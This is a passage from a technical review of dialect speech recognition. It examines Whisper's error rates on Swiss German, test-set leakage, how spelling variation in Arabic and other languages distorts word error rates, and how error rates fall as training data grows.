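| Valais | 29.3 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
| Bern | 25.9 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Basel | 25.0 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Eastern Switzerland | 21.3 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Grisons | 19.6 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| Zurich | 18.3 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Central Switzerland | 17.6 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 6.9 |

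Before fine-tuning, Whisper made two thirds more errors on Valais speech than on Central Swiss speech. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst regions from 12 points to 3. Paonessa, Timmel and colleagues had also reported this result in *Whisper Fine-tuning for Swiss German*. Pooling the dialects in training evidently helped the weakest regions most. After fine-tuning, Bern had the highest error rate, even though the training data included 176 hours of debates from the Bernese parliament.

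The order of the regions is less certain than the narrowing. In *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024) ran Whisper large-v3 on SwissDial, a corpus of eight speakers, each with a different dialect. For each speaker they kept the 500 sentences whose dialect version was closest to the Standard German original. The WER ranged from 16.9% for Grisons to 29.7% for the Walser dialect. Walser German descends from the German of Valais, so the two tests agree on which speech is hardest, and the researchers note that Swiss people also consider Walser the most difficult dialect to understand. But the speaker from Lucerne had the second-highest rate, 27.6%, although Lucerne lies in Central Switzerland, the easiest region in the table. Because SwissDial has only one speaker per dialect, its figures reflect the individual speaker as much as the dialect.

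Newer work has not settled the order. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (D'Intino and Hutter, 2025) breaks its results down by anonymised broadcasting station, and Akeret gives only overall figures.

### Beyond prompted sentences

The gains from this fine-tuning are much smaller on other kinds of speech. Timmel and colleagues tested their model on five Swiss German collections, with these results for WER:

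| Test material | Whisper large-v2, zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| STT4SG-350, prompted sentences | 22.4 | 12.1 | 46% |
| SDS-200, prompted sentences | 27.9 | 16.7 | 40% |
| Speeches in the Bernese parliament | 28.2 | 21.0 | 26% |
| Television programmes | 28.4 | 26.3 | 7% |
| A doctor's telephone call with a patient | 38.0 | 34.5 | 9% |

The telephone call lasts only 13 minutes, so its figures are rough. The television result rests on 20 hours of programmes with human-written subtitles, which often condense what a speaker says and so raise the WER of a faithful transcript. But both versions of the model are scored against the same subtitles, and the improvement almost disappears. An earlier version, fine-tuned only on the 502 hours of prompted sentences and parliamentary speech, joined into longer clips, did worse on television than Whisper without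 fine-tuning, with a BLEU score of 51.6 against 63.6. The score rose to 64.7 only after the team added television speech and Standard German to the training data.

D'Intino and Hutter built SRB-300 to address this problem. The corpus contains 303 hours from 39 regional radio and television stations, including news, weather reports, interviews and discussions, some of them outdoors. Fine-tuning on it lowered the WER of Whisper large-v3 from 21.1% to 17.1% on 44 hours of held-out speech. A recogniser that Plüss and colleagues had fine-tuned on STT4SG-350 had a WER of 14.0% on that corpus's own test but 44.4% on the broadcasts. Fine-tuning Whisper medium on STT4SG-350 raised its WER on the broadcasts from 27.2% to 31.4%. Prompted sentences are therefore a poor substitute for broadcast speech, both for testing and for training.

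The 17.1% error rate has its own weakness, because Whisper large-v3 drafted the reference transcripts. D'Intino and Hutter did this to save time, and students then corrected the drafts. The students were told to leave tenses alone, to keep compounds if the meaning was right, and to change a translation only if it was clearly wrong. Where several Standard German wordings were acceptable, the reference therefore tended to keep Whisper's. This favours large-v3 over other recognisers, and it favours any model trained on transcripts made the same way. If a second group had written the references from the audio alone, the error rate for the same output would probably have been higher.

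The 30% WER on podcasts in *SwissGPC v1.0* is less affected by this problem because it was measured against manual transcripts. But the sample had only 100 clips, and their WERs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

Nearly all of these figures are for Whisper models from 2022 to 2024. In May 2026, Akeret knew of no published test of open LLM-based recognisers on Swiss German. On Arabic dialects, the best systems of October 2026 made about half as many errors as Whisper large-v3. A similar improvement on Swiss German is plausible, but published tests do not yet cover it.

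### What readers make of the output

Dolev and colleagues also asked people to judge Whisper's output. To find out whether it could transcribe interviews for a study on suicide prevention, they translated about 30 minutes of mock clinical interviews from Swiss German into Standard German themselves. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 33% on the continuous recordings and 37% on the same speech cut into short clips.

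Twenty-eight native speakers of German or Swiss German then rated 119 output sentences against the researchers' translations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.36 for preserved meaning and 4.39 for fluency. A 4 for meaning meant that the sentence had lost something but still meant broadly the same. With a WER of about a third, these high ratings suggest that many of the counted errors did little damage to meaning or fluency.

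Word error rate (WER) can make Whisper's transcripts look worse than they are. Whisper tends to drop small words such as "halt" and "einfach", which affect the tone of a German sentence but not its facts, and it switches between the two past tenses within a single passage. Where the reference was "und darum ist es ein bisschen beides" ("and so it's a bit of both"), Whisper wrote "Darum ist es beides" ("So it's both"). Three of seven words are missing, which gives a WER of 43% for a fairly small loss of meaning. In a clip from the Bernese parliament, a speaker said "und das isch schlächt" ("and that is bad"), and Whisper wrote "Und das ist schlecht". This is correct, but its WER is 33% because the official minutes used as the reference omit the "und".

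The averages also hide errors that would matter a great deal in a clinic. Whisper turned "something small" into "something huge" and a quarter past six into 4.15. Four of the 16 transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had spoken. In an interview about the death of the speaker's mother, Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much". The raters were students, colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, and they judged each sentence against a written translation without hearing the audio. Their ratings support using Whisper for a first draft, and Dolev and colleagues advise checking the recording in case of doubt.

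### How many of the errors are real?

Akeret tried to measure the share of acceptable differences on a larger scale. He fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on up to 1,367 hours of Swiss speech with Standard German text, mostly television with professional subtitles. He tested it on the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set, which the FHNW Institute for Data Science, a Swiss university group, published in 2021. The institute says the set contains 13 hours of speech with a dialect mix close to that of the population. Whisper's WER on the set's 5,750 clips fell from 28.6% to 25.6% after fine-tuning.

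He then wrote a rule-based program to sort the clips. It reduces German words to their base forms, matches words that sound alike, and uses lists of dialect synonyms to decide whether an output differs from the reference in wording or in content. These are the results for the fine-tuned model:

| Category | Clips | Contribution to the WER (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or trivially different | 1,493 | 0.8 |
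| Correct content in different words | 2,211 | 10.7 |
| Partly wrong | 1,805 | 11.8 |
| Wrong | 241 | 2.2 |

Akeret counts only the partly wrong and wrong clips as real errors and puts their contribution at 13.8 points, although the rounded rows add up to 14.0. He also checked 60 clips by hand and found that the program had been too strict. About 40% of the "partly wrong" clips and 31% of the "wrong" ones differed only in wording. Removing those shares gives

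0.60 × 11.8 + 0.69 × 2.2 ≈ 8.6

which matches his corrected error rate of 8.5%, allowing for rounding.

Most of his examples of acceptable differences are convincing, such as "hat gemacht" for "machte" (both "did"), "2½" for "zweieinhalb", and the Swiss spelling "grosse" for "große". They also agree with what Dolev and colleagues found by reading transcripts. The percentages are much less certain, because the correction depends on a very small sample. If 20 of the 60 clips came from the "partly wrong" category, the true share of harmless ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and the corrected error rate anywhere from about 6% to 11%.

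The correction also only lowers the error rate. Akeret gives no estimate of how many clips the program wrongly accepted as correct in content, and any such clips would raise the rate again. On the other hand, the 13.8 points include all word errors in "partly wrong" clips, even harmless ones. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than his estimates.

SRB-300 offers a rough check because its references keep Whisper's wording wherever the students found it acceptable, so harmless differences should make up less of the score. Whisper large-v3 still had a WER of 21.1% on it before fine-tuning. Some of this may come from Whisper wording a clip differently on a second run, and broadcasts are harder to recognise than prompted sentences. But the result is a reason not to treat 8.5% as the error rate for Swiss German in general.

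The gap between Swiss German and Standard German recognition depends on which Swiss German error rate is right. Timmel and colleagues measured a WER of 6.5% for Whisper large-v2 on the read-aloud Standard German of Common Voice. The sentences in Akeret's test set also come from German Common Voice, so the two tests use similar text, although the models differ. Compared with that 6.5%, the Swiss German error rate is 19 points higher if every counted error is real, 7 points if 13.8% is right and only 2 points if 8.5% is right.

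Akeret's comparison of the 13.8% with the 17.1% and 17.5% that competing systems reached is also unsupported, because those are ordinary WERs that still count harmless differences. He argues that the competitors had learned the wording of their tests and so had fewer harmless differences to remove. That may be true, but he did not sort their errors. He also did not publish the same breakdown for Whisper before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell whether his 3 points of improvement came from fewer mistakes or only from wording closer to the references.

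### Did developers train on their tests?

Test-set leakage occurs when a model's training data include material from its test, so the model can score well by memorising that material. Akeret lists three systems as "contaminated", but their training data relate to their tests in quite different ways.

| System | Test set | WER before fine-tuning (%) | WER after (%) | Relation of training data to test |
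|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timmel and colleagues | STT4SG-350 | 22.4 | 12.1 | Same corpus, but other speakers and other sentences |
| D'Intino and Hutter | SRB-300 | 21.1 | 17.1 | Same corpus and other clips, but possibly some of the same speakers |
| Nizar Michaud's model (2024) | All Swiss German Dialects Test Set | Not stated | 17.5 | Developer's description lists the test set among the data for training and evaluation |
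| Akeret | All Swiss German Dialects Test Set | 28.6 | 25.6 | Other sources |

Michaud's model is the only one that may have been trained on its own test set. Akeret quotes a description of it as "trained and evaluated" on a list of datasets that includes the test set. This does not prove that the test recordings were in the training data, but it means the 17.5% figure cannot be used to measure how well the model handles new speech.

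The final scores in the table should not be ranked against one another. Before any fine-tuning, Whisper's WER is 6 to 7 points higher on Akeret's test set than on the other two, so part of the gap between his 25.6% and the other two scores, 12.1% and 17.1%, reflects a harder test.

Akeret objects that largely the same research groups produced the training data and the test used by Timmel and colleagues, with the same method and the same style of reference text. Fine-tuning could then teach a model which of several correct wordings the references tend to use. This effect is real, and the small gains on television and telephone speech are consistent with it, but it cannot explain the whole improvement. The seven regions share the same 3,515 reference sentences, so learning their style should help every region by a similar amount. Yet the WER fell by 16.6 points for Valais and by 6.9 for Central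 Switzerland. If the benefit from style was about equal everywhere, it was at most 7 points, and the other 10 points in Valais came from recognising the dialect better. Style could matter somewhat more in dialects whose vocabulary leads Whisper to a different synonym, but hardly enough to explain a difference of that size.

Akeret also objects that Timmel and colleagues ran Whisper through WhisperX, a program that finds the speech in a recording before transcribing it, which may lower the WER a little. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.0% on STT4SG-350 in their test and 23.0% in that of Dolev and colleagues, so such differences in set-up probably account for about one point. They can matter more on other recordings. The clips in Akeret's test set begin with about two seconds of silence on average, and trimming it lowered the WER of one of his early models from 30.5% to 27.3%, about the same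 improvement as he got from fine-tuning.

For SRB-300 the overlap is larger. Parts of the same broadcast can appear in both the training and the test data, and D'Intino and Hutter could not keep speakers separate because the corpus has no speaker labels. They did reserve 6 hours from six stations that were not in the training data, and scores improved markedly on those as well. But the references for the whole corpus began as Whisper drafts, so testing on new stations does not remove the advantage this gives.

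Akeret writes that nobody had tested a Swiss German system on data from outside its training corpus, but Plüss and colleagues did so in 2023, on the same test set he uses. Their XLS-R model, fine-tuned only on STT4SG-350, had a WER of 19.9% on the public part of the set and 20.7% on the private part. This older model did better than his without access to the test recordings. His objection still partly applies, because he reports that speakers for both corpora translated Standard German prompts, whereas his own training data were natural broadcasts with condensed subtitles. But the sentences in one corpus come from newspapers and parliaments, and those in the other come from Common Voice.

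A data leak probably affects the zero-shot figures too. When Timmel and colleagues ran Whisper on the title music of a Swiss weather programme, it output "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("subtitles by SWISS TXT"), a credit that appears only in subtitle files, so Whisper was almost certainly trained on Swiss broadcasts. To keep their television test fair, they used only programmes that aired after the release of Whisper large-v2.

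### A model trained on its own test

To show how much leakage can distort a score, Akeret fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on the recordings and reference texts of the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set, then scored it on 200 clips from the same set. The WER fell from 25.7% to 13.9%. In a preliminary experiment, Phi-4-multimodal, an LLM-based model from Microsoft, reached 3.9% when trained and tested the same way.

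Thirteen hours of test material in the training data are enough to produce a score that looks like a record. Leakage may be a greater danger with LLM-based recognisers, which can reproduce a memorised sentence from slight cues in the audio. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the developers state exactly what they trained the model on.

Timmel and colleagues and D'Intino and Hutter never trained their models on the test clips, so their results did not benefit from leaked test data. Akeret's model, which did train on test clips, cut the word error rate by 46%, as did the model of Timmel and colleagues. He takes this as a sign that matching the references' style can achieve as much as leakage. The figures come from different versions of Whisper on different tests, so the match may well be a coincidence.

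The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of style, because training on the test set exposes a model to the voices, the exact sentences, the dialect words and the style of the references all at once. Akeret describes the leaked model as having no Swiss German training data, but it was trained on the 13 hours of test recordings, which are Swiss German speech.

He also compares the 11.8 points gained from leakage with a gain of only 0.08 points from 1,367 hours of training without leakage. The 0.08 is wrong because he subtracts a score on all 5,750 clips (25.60%) from a score on the 200 easier ones (25.68%). On the full set, the gain without leakage is 2.96 points, which is still small compared with the gain from leakage.

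Models that Akeret had fine-tuned on other Swiss German speech gained less from the leaked data and ended between 16.5% and 20.9%. He concludes that scores on the benchmark depend more on matching conventions than on understanding dialect. A simpler explanation is that these models had adapted to subtitles and needed more than three passes over the test data to learn a new style. Fine-tuning on half of the test set and scoring on the other half, with no speakers or sentences in common, would show how much a model gains from learning the style of the references without seeing the answers.

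## How can errors be counted when a dialect has no fixed spelling?

A dialect word can have several correct spellings, but the scoring program counts any spelling that differs from the reference transcript as an error. A recogniser can therefore identify every word of a dialect sentence correctly and still get a high word error rate (WER). Evaluators can standardise the text before scoring, agree on one spelling, accept several, count character errors instead of word errors, or ask people to judge the output. Each method reduces the penalty for differences that do not matter, but may also reduce it for real mistakes.

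### One phrase, four spellings

Egyptians write "I told him" in at least four ways, according to *WERd* (Ali, Nakov and colleagues, 2017). Copied letter by letter into the Latin alphabet, these are *qlt lh*, *qltlh*, *qwlt lh* and *qwltlh*. Writers can include or omit the letter w for the short vowel, and they can join "him" to the verb or write it separately.

The table shows how a perfect recogniser would score on this phrase, depending on which spellings it and the transcriber happened to choose.

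| Reference | Output | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qlt lh | qlt lh | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| qlt lh | qltlh | 1 substituted, 1 deleted | 100% | 1 deleted (the space) | 17% |
| qlt lh | qwltlh | 1 substituted, 1 deleted | 100% | 1 inserted, 1 deleted | 33% |
| qwltlh | qlt lh | 1 substituted, 1 inserted | 200% | 1 inserted, 1 deleted | 33% |

In a ten-word sentence where every other word matched, the phrase could still add 20 points to the WER.

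Habash, Eryani and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography*, found 27 online spellings of one Egyptian Arabic word meaning "he does not say it". The most common spelling had about 26,000 search results and the next about 13,000. The researchers argue that, apart from typing slips, no spelling of a dialect word can be called incorrect.

People who transcribe the same recording therefore disagree. Ali and colleagues asked five native speakers to transcribe two hours of Egyptian broadcast news word for word, spelling as they thought right. Any two of them agreed on 71% to 91% of words, or 83% to 93% after light standardisation. A typical transcriber scored against a colleague would have a WER of about 15%. Sada-ASR's WER on Egyptian is lower, at 9.5%, which would be hard to achieve unless its spelling matched that of the test transcripts. Its developers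 trained it partly on transcripts by their own annotators. If the same team wrote the test transcripts, Sada-ASR had an advantage over its competitors.

### Standardising the text before scoring

The easiest remedy is text normalisation, which means rewriting both the reference and the output by fixed rules before comparing them. The usual rules for Arabic delete vowel marks and merge letters that writers often interchange, such as the different forms of alef, the first letter of the alphabet. The normaliser in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go Without Changing Its Weights?* (2026), a study of Saudi and Gulf speech, also shortens strings of repeated letters and deletes everything except Arabic letters, digits and spaces.

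*What Is in a WER?* measures how each rule affects the word error rate (WER) on 1.8 hours of Sudanese broadcast speech. The table gives the WER, in per cent, as each rule is added to the previous ones.

| Rules applied so far | Whisper large-v3, zero-shot | Whisper turbo, fine-tuned on 3 hours of Sudanese television |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 71.5 |
| Delete punctuation and vowel marks | 65.3 | 71.5 |
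| Merge forms of alef | 61.9 | 68.2 |
| Merge forms of ya and of the glottal stop | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Merge two word endings that look alike | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Join "and" to the next word | 59.3 | 58.8 |

Normalisation lowered the WER by 7 points for the first model and 13 for the second. This reversed their ranking, although the difference between them was not statistically significant with or without normalisation. Whisper's own general-purpose normaliser lowered the WER by at most one point, because it does not merge Arabic letters.

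Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's gain came from the last rule. The Arabic word for "and" is a single letter. It is written separately in the television transcripts used for training but attached to the next word in most of the test transcripts, so fine-tuning had taught the model a spelling that was scored as wrong on this test.

The same rule can also raise an error rate. In a second test set, "and" is a separate word, as in the training data, and joining it raised the fine-tuned model's WER from 41.9% to 43.5%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were divided by fewer reference words.

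Normalisation rules can also merge words with different meanings. The guidelines for writers in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) accept a variant spelling only if the meaning stays the same. Their example is a verb that means "asked" when written with a hamza, the sign for a glottal stop, and "leaked" without it. The normaliser that Khaled and colleagues used removes the hamza from alef, so writing "leaked" for "asked" would not count as an error.

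One safeguard is to publish scores with and without normalisation, as *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark for Levantine Arabic, does. The two scores differed greatly only for systems trained on normalised text.

### Agreeing on one spelling

Transcribers could also follow a shared convention. Arabic and Swiss German both have one, but the two conventions have opposite priorities.

The Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA) covered only Egyptian when it was introduced in 2012. Habash and colleagues extended it to the dialects of 28 cities, from Rabat to Muscat. It gives each word one spelling and preserves dialect grammar and word order. Where a dialect pronounces a consonant differently from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), however, writers usually keep the MSA letter. In the online guidelines, *CODA*, the word for "road" is always spelled with a final MSA q, though its last sound is a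 glottal stop in Damascus, "dj" in Abu Dhabi and "dz" among Bedouin speakers in Riyadh. The spelling hides much of the difference in pronunciation, so Habash and colleagues designed a separate phonetic alphabet to record it.

Under the CODA rules, "I told him" is spelled *qlt lh*, but few people follow the rules without training. Habash and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 24% of words in Egyptian text depart from these rules. A recogniser that spelled like ordinary Egyptians would have a word error rate of about 24% against CODA transcripts, even if it recognised every word correctly.

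The spelling convention also affects which outputs count as errors. Khaled and colleagues' Lebanese transcripts spell "a lot" with a t, as Lebanese speakers pronounce it. Sada-ASR wrote the word with the MSA letter th 265 times, while Microsoft's system never did. Under CODA, the MSA letter would have been correct. When the researchers counted several such letter pairs as equal, Sada-ASR's deficit on Lebanese fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

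Sada-ASR also replaced some Lebanese words with their MSA equivalents, including the word for "this" 126 times and the word for "we" 121 times. If these replacements were not counted as errors, a system that turns Lebanese into MSA would score as well as one that transcribes it faithfully.

Dieth spelling, a Swiss German system named after Eugen Dieth, uses familiar German spelling habits to write each dialect roughly as it sounds (Nigmatulina, Kew and Samardžić, 2020, *ASR for Non-standardised Languages with Dialectal Variation*). Trained transcribers often use it, but the Swiss public has not adopted it. In ArchiMob, a collection of 43 interviews in 14 dialects, the word for "evening" has 18 spellings, including *aabig*, *obet* and *zabig*. Some reflect regional pronunciation, which Dieth spelling is meant to preserve, and others probably reflect the habits of the five transcribers, but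 a scoring program cannot distinguish the two.

In one of the researchers' examples, a woman says that her husband was thirty and she was twenty-two:

- Reference: *han ich den min maa isch drììssgi gsii und ììch äbe zwaijezwänzgi guet*
- Output: *han ich de mim ja esch driissgi gsii und ich äbe zwai zwänzgi guet*

The output has eight errors against 13 reference words, a WER of 62%. Only two are clearly mishearings, *mim ja* for *min maa* ("my husband"). The other six look like differences in spelling or accent. Without them, the WER would be 15%.

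### Accepting several spellings

An evaluator can instead accept any spelling on a list. ArchiMob makes this easy because it links each dialect form to a standardised, German-like form, which reduces 73,899 distinct word forms to 31,755. Nigmatulina and colleagues counted a word as correct if it shared its standardised form with the reference word. This lowered the WER of their best dialect-writing system from 42.2% to 21.3%, below the 29.4% of a system trained to write the standardised forms. But the method ignores regional differences, so a system that wrote *obig* for a speaker who said *aabig* would not be penalised.

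Where no such links exist, researchers can collect several transcripts of each recording and accept a word that matches any of them. Ali and colleagues scored one recogniser against each of their five Egyptian transcripts separately and got WERs between 42.9% and 48.9%, compared with 25.3% when they used all five together. Spelling explains only part of this drop, because the transcribers also differed over whether to write names such as "BBC" in Latin letters and whether to include fillers such as "I mean".

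*Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), which describes the MGB-3 test of Egyptian YouTube videos, reports a smaller effect. Using four transcripts instead of one lowered the average WER from 63.2% to 58.0%. Extra transcripts don't help when the recogniser has misrecognised a word, and this one misrecognised many. They lowered the WER by about 4 points in the genres where it was above 65%, compared with 5 to 7 points in the others.

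Multiple transcripts are expensive, so Ali and colleagues looked for spelling variants in half a billion Arabic tweets. They searched for strings of one to four words that appeared between the same neighbouring words and had similar spellings, and kept 11 million pairs. Under their measure, WERd, either member of a pair counts as correct. Scored against the first transcript, the recogniser had a WER of 46.2% and a WERd of 34.3%.

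However, only about 3 of those 12 points came from the variants. The rest came from replacing WER with translation edit rate, the machine-translation measure on which WERd builds. The tweets also produced some false matches. About 8% of the 865 variants that WERd accepted in the test were wrong, so it left around 70 real errors uncounted.

Newer methods use AI to propose variants and people to check them. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro list acceptable spellings for each word in context, in 22 languages. Native speakers then corrected the lists, which took 1.2 minutes per utterance, half as long as transcribing it. Their measure, OIWER, counts errors against the combination of accepted spellings closest to the recogniser's output. For their best recogniser,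 OIWER was on average 6.3 points lower than WER. Gemini's error rate was 18.1 points higher than that recogniser's under WER, but 11.5 points higher under OIWER. In Tamil, the gap shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3, so most of Gemini's apparent disadvantage there came from spelling differences.

A language model may also invent spellings that nobody uses. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) therefore took candidate spellings from the outputs of several recognisers, and annotators removed wrong ones and added missing ones. The resulting 100-hour benchmark averages 1.5 accepted forms per word. The paper gives no ordinary WERs for the same outputs, so it does not show how much the extra forms changed the scores.

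The table compares the effect of accepting more than one spelling in four of these tests.

| Speech | What the scoring accepts | Ordinary WER (%) | Tolerant WER (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian news | Any of five transcripts | 42.9–48.9 | 25.3 | Ali and colleagues |
| Egyptian YouTube videos | Any of four transcripts | 63.2 | 58.0 | *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* |
| Swiss German interviews | Any dialect form of the word | 42.2 | 21.3 | Nigmatulina and colleagues |
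| Malayalam | Variants checked by native speakers | 30.1 | 16.0 | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Hindi | Variants checked by native speakers | 13.2 | 8.9 | Bhogale and colleagues |

Tolerant scoring lowered the WER for Hindi by 4 points even though Hindi has a standard spelling, mainly because loanwords have several spellings. It would probably lower the error rate on other standard varieties too, so the gap between a dialect and the standard would shrink by less than the dialect's error rate falls. We can't tell how much the gap would shrink for Arabic or Swiss German, because none of those tests in the table scored the standard variety in the same way.

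### Counting characters

The character error rate (CER) can be calculated without a list of spelling variants. On ArchiMob, the dialect-writing system and the one trained on standardised forms had nearly the same CER, 14.6% and 14.8%, although their WERs were 13 points apart. In *Dialect Matters*, Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested a Hindi recogniser on varieties of Indian languages. Its WER was higher where more of the words in the transcripts occurred only once (a correlation of 0.7), but the relationship with CER was not significant. The researchers take words that occur only once as a sign of inconsistent spelling, but such words can also reflect a rich vocabulary or a small sample, so the link to spelling is uncertain.

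CER also gives little weight to some serious mistakes. In Lebanese, Sada-ASR sometimes dropped one letter from a verb, which changed "he becomes" to "I become". Some teams delete spaces before calculating CER, so wrongly joined or split words are not counted as errors.

CER can help show whether a high WER comes only from spelling differences. The lowest CER on Moroccan in Arab Voices was 46%. In the worked example, the two most different spellings of "I told him" give a CER of only 33%, and few sentences would differ that much in every word. Many of the Moroccan errors must therefore be recognition mistakes rather than spelling differences.

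### Asking people to judge

A person can accept a valid spelling that is missing from a list of variants. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output, then scored the output against the corrected version. The WER was much lower than against the original transcripts because the transcribers left acceptable spellings alone. The corrected and original transcripts differed by 20.4% WER, though some of that difference came from the original transcribers' mistakes and unclear audio rather than spelling variation. OIWER still differed by 6.9 points from the WER based on corrections.

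People who correct a draft transcript, such as the Whisper output used as a starting point for the Swiss broadcasts, may also miss errors in it. Human judges also disagree with one another. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) checked their own reviewers and concluded that they needed a more robust procedure.

Evaluators can also judge directly whether a transcript preserves the meaning, as in the ratings of Whisper's Swiss German output. Akeret, who sorted Swiss German errors into differences in wording and differences in content, recommends publishing a meaning-based score alongside the ordinary word error rate. Without the word error rate, readers cannot see how many errors the judges chose to disregard.

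### Taigi and its competing writing systems

A recogniser for Taigi, or Taiwanese Hokkien, can write speech in Taigi's own character spelling or translate it into Mandarin, so two systems may produce text in different languages. Both languages use Chinese characters, but speakers of one cannot understand the other without learning it.

In *Breeze Taigi*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Mandarin text as the reference for Taigi recordings. They took 30 government announcements that exist in both languages, each about 30 seconds long. They transcribed the Mandarin recordings with a recogniser, refined the text with a language model, and had experts check it. They scored by character because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

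| System | Written output | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BreezeASR-Taigi (Lan and colleagues) | Mandarin | 30.1 |
| Taiwanese Input Method (Ministry of Education) | Taigi, then translated into Mandarin | 30.7 |
| Yating (commercial) | Mandarin | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Taigi, then translated into Mandarin | 32.5 |
| Breeze ASR 25 (built for Taiwanese Mandarin) | Mandarin | 50.0 |

Two of the systems write Taigi spelling, which Lan and colleagues describe as the linguistically accurate form. To score these systems, the researchers had to translate their output into Mandarin, so any translation error or unexpected wording counted against the recogniser. The top four systems are within 2.4 points of one another on about 15 minutes of speech. The test shows that all four beat Breeze ASR 25, but not which of them recognises Taigi best.

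The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect Taigi recogniser might not reach a CER of 0%, but they do not estimate what its CER would be. A fluent speaker could transcribe the Taigi recordings and translate them into Mandarin. Scoring that translation would show roughly how much of the 30% comes from the method.

When two languages share characters, counting character errors can also miss a voice that speaks the wrong one. Lan and colleagues built a Taigi voice and asked five people to judge it on 20 texts. The listeners marked only 3.6% of characters as wrong and gave it a perfect 5 for naturalness, but only 59.2% of the words that should have been in Taigi were pronounced correctly in Taigi. A competing voice had slightly more wrong characters, 5.4%, but pronounced 89.8% of those words correctly. The researchers say their voice often switches to Mandarin pronunciation for names and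 technical terms, as many bilingual Taiwanese do. This switch barely affects the character count because the written text stays the same.

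## Is too little training data the cause?

Spelling differences explain only some of the errors that recognisers make on dialects. The usual explanation for the rest is a shortage of transcribed dialect speech for training, and this is partly right. In the experiments below, each doubling of the training speech in a variety cuts the word error rate (WER) by roughly 10% to 35%. But varieties with equal amounts of training speech can still have different error rates, and the number of published hours for an Arabic dialect poorly predicts how well recognisers handle it.

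### Forty hours of Jamaican songs

In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They collected 5,110 hand-transcribed 30-second clips of Jamaican music and fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on 20, 35 or 40 hours of them.

| Whisper version | Parameters (millions) | WER after 20 hours (%) | After 35 hours (%) | After 40 hours (%) | Reduction from 20 to 40 hours |
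|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 79 | 73 | 70 | 11% |
| Base | 74 | 69 | 60 | 58 | 16% |
| Small | 244 | 51 | 44 | 41 | 20% |
| Medium | 769 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 25% |

The researchers lacked the computing power to fine-tune Whisper Large, which had a word error rate of 89% without it. Whisper Tiny, about a fortieth of its size, had a lower error rate after 20 hours of training.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results, with M for the number of parameters, D for the hours of training audio and the WER as a fraction:

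WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the data cuts the WER by 17% (a factor of 2^(−0.269), or 0.83). Halving the WER takes about 13 times as much data (2^(1/0.269)). Lowering Whisper Medium's WER from 30% to 15% would take about 530 hours of transcribed songs instead of 40. Lowering it to 5%, the rate Madden and colleagues give for Whisper Large on standard English, would take about 31,000 hours.

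These projections are very uncertain. The formula is based on 12 results that span a single doubling of the data, and it assumes that every model gains equally from more data. But in the table, doubling the data cut Tiny's WER by 11% and Medium's by 25%. If Medium kept improving at its own rate, halving its WER would take about 5 times the data, and reaching 5% would take about 3,000 hours.

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) proposes a system to help emergency dispatchers with Caribbean callers. The researchers chose Whisper Medium over Large partly because they read the formula as showing that more data helps more than a larger model. But the difference is tiny, since doubling the data cuts the WER by 17% and doubling the model's size cuts it by 16%.

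The drop from 89% to 30% also overstates how much the models learned about Patois pronunciation. The clips are songs, so the models also had to adapt to singing and instruments. Whisper has no setting for Patois and probably wrote many words in English spelling, which counts as an error against a Patois transcript. A model can learn a new spelling quickly, and Medium's WER was already about 52% at the first measurement during training. Madden and colleagues do not say which clips they used for testing, or whether the songs or singers in those clips also appear in the training data.

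Patois is also an unusual example of a dialect. Madden and colleagues call it a language, and linguists often class it as an English-based creole with its own grammar. Galbraith and colleagues describe a continuum between Patois and Standard English, with most Jamaicans speaking something in between. A variety closer to its standard should start with a lower error rate and have less to gain from more training data.

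### What a doubling is worth in other languages

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) tests 13 languages over a much wider range of training data. The last column of the table is calculated from the two end points of each range, assuming that every doubling of the training data cuts the WER by the same proportion.

| Language | Model | Hours of training speech | WER (%) | Reduction per doubling |
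|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Whisper | 1 to 50 | 26.4 to 2.1 | 36% |
| Xhosa | Whisper | 1 to 50 | 33.6 to 5.3 | 28% |
| Bambara | MMS | 1 to 20 | 72.2 to 19.0 | 27% |
| Luganda | Whisper | 1 to 200 | 98.9 to 20.5 | 19% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 1 to 200 | 100 to 32.4 | 14% |

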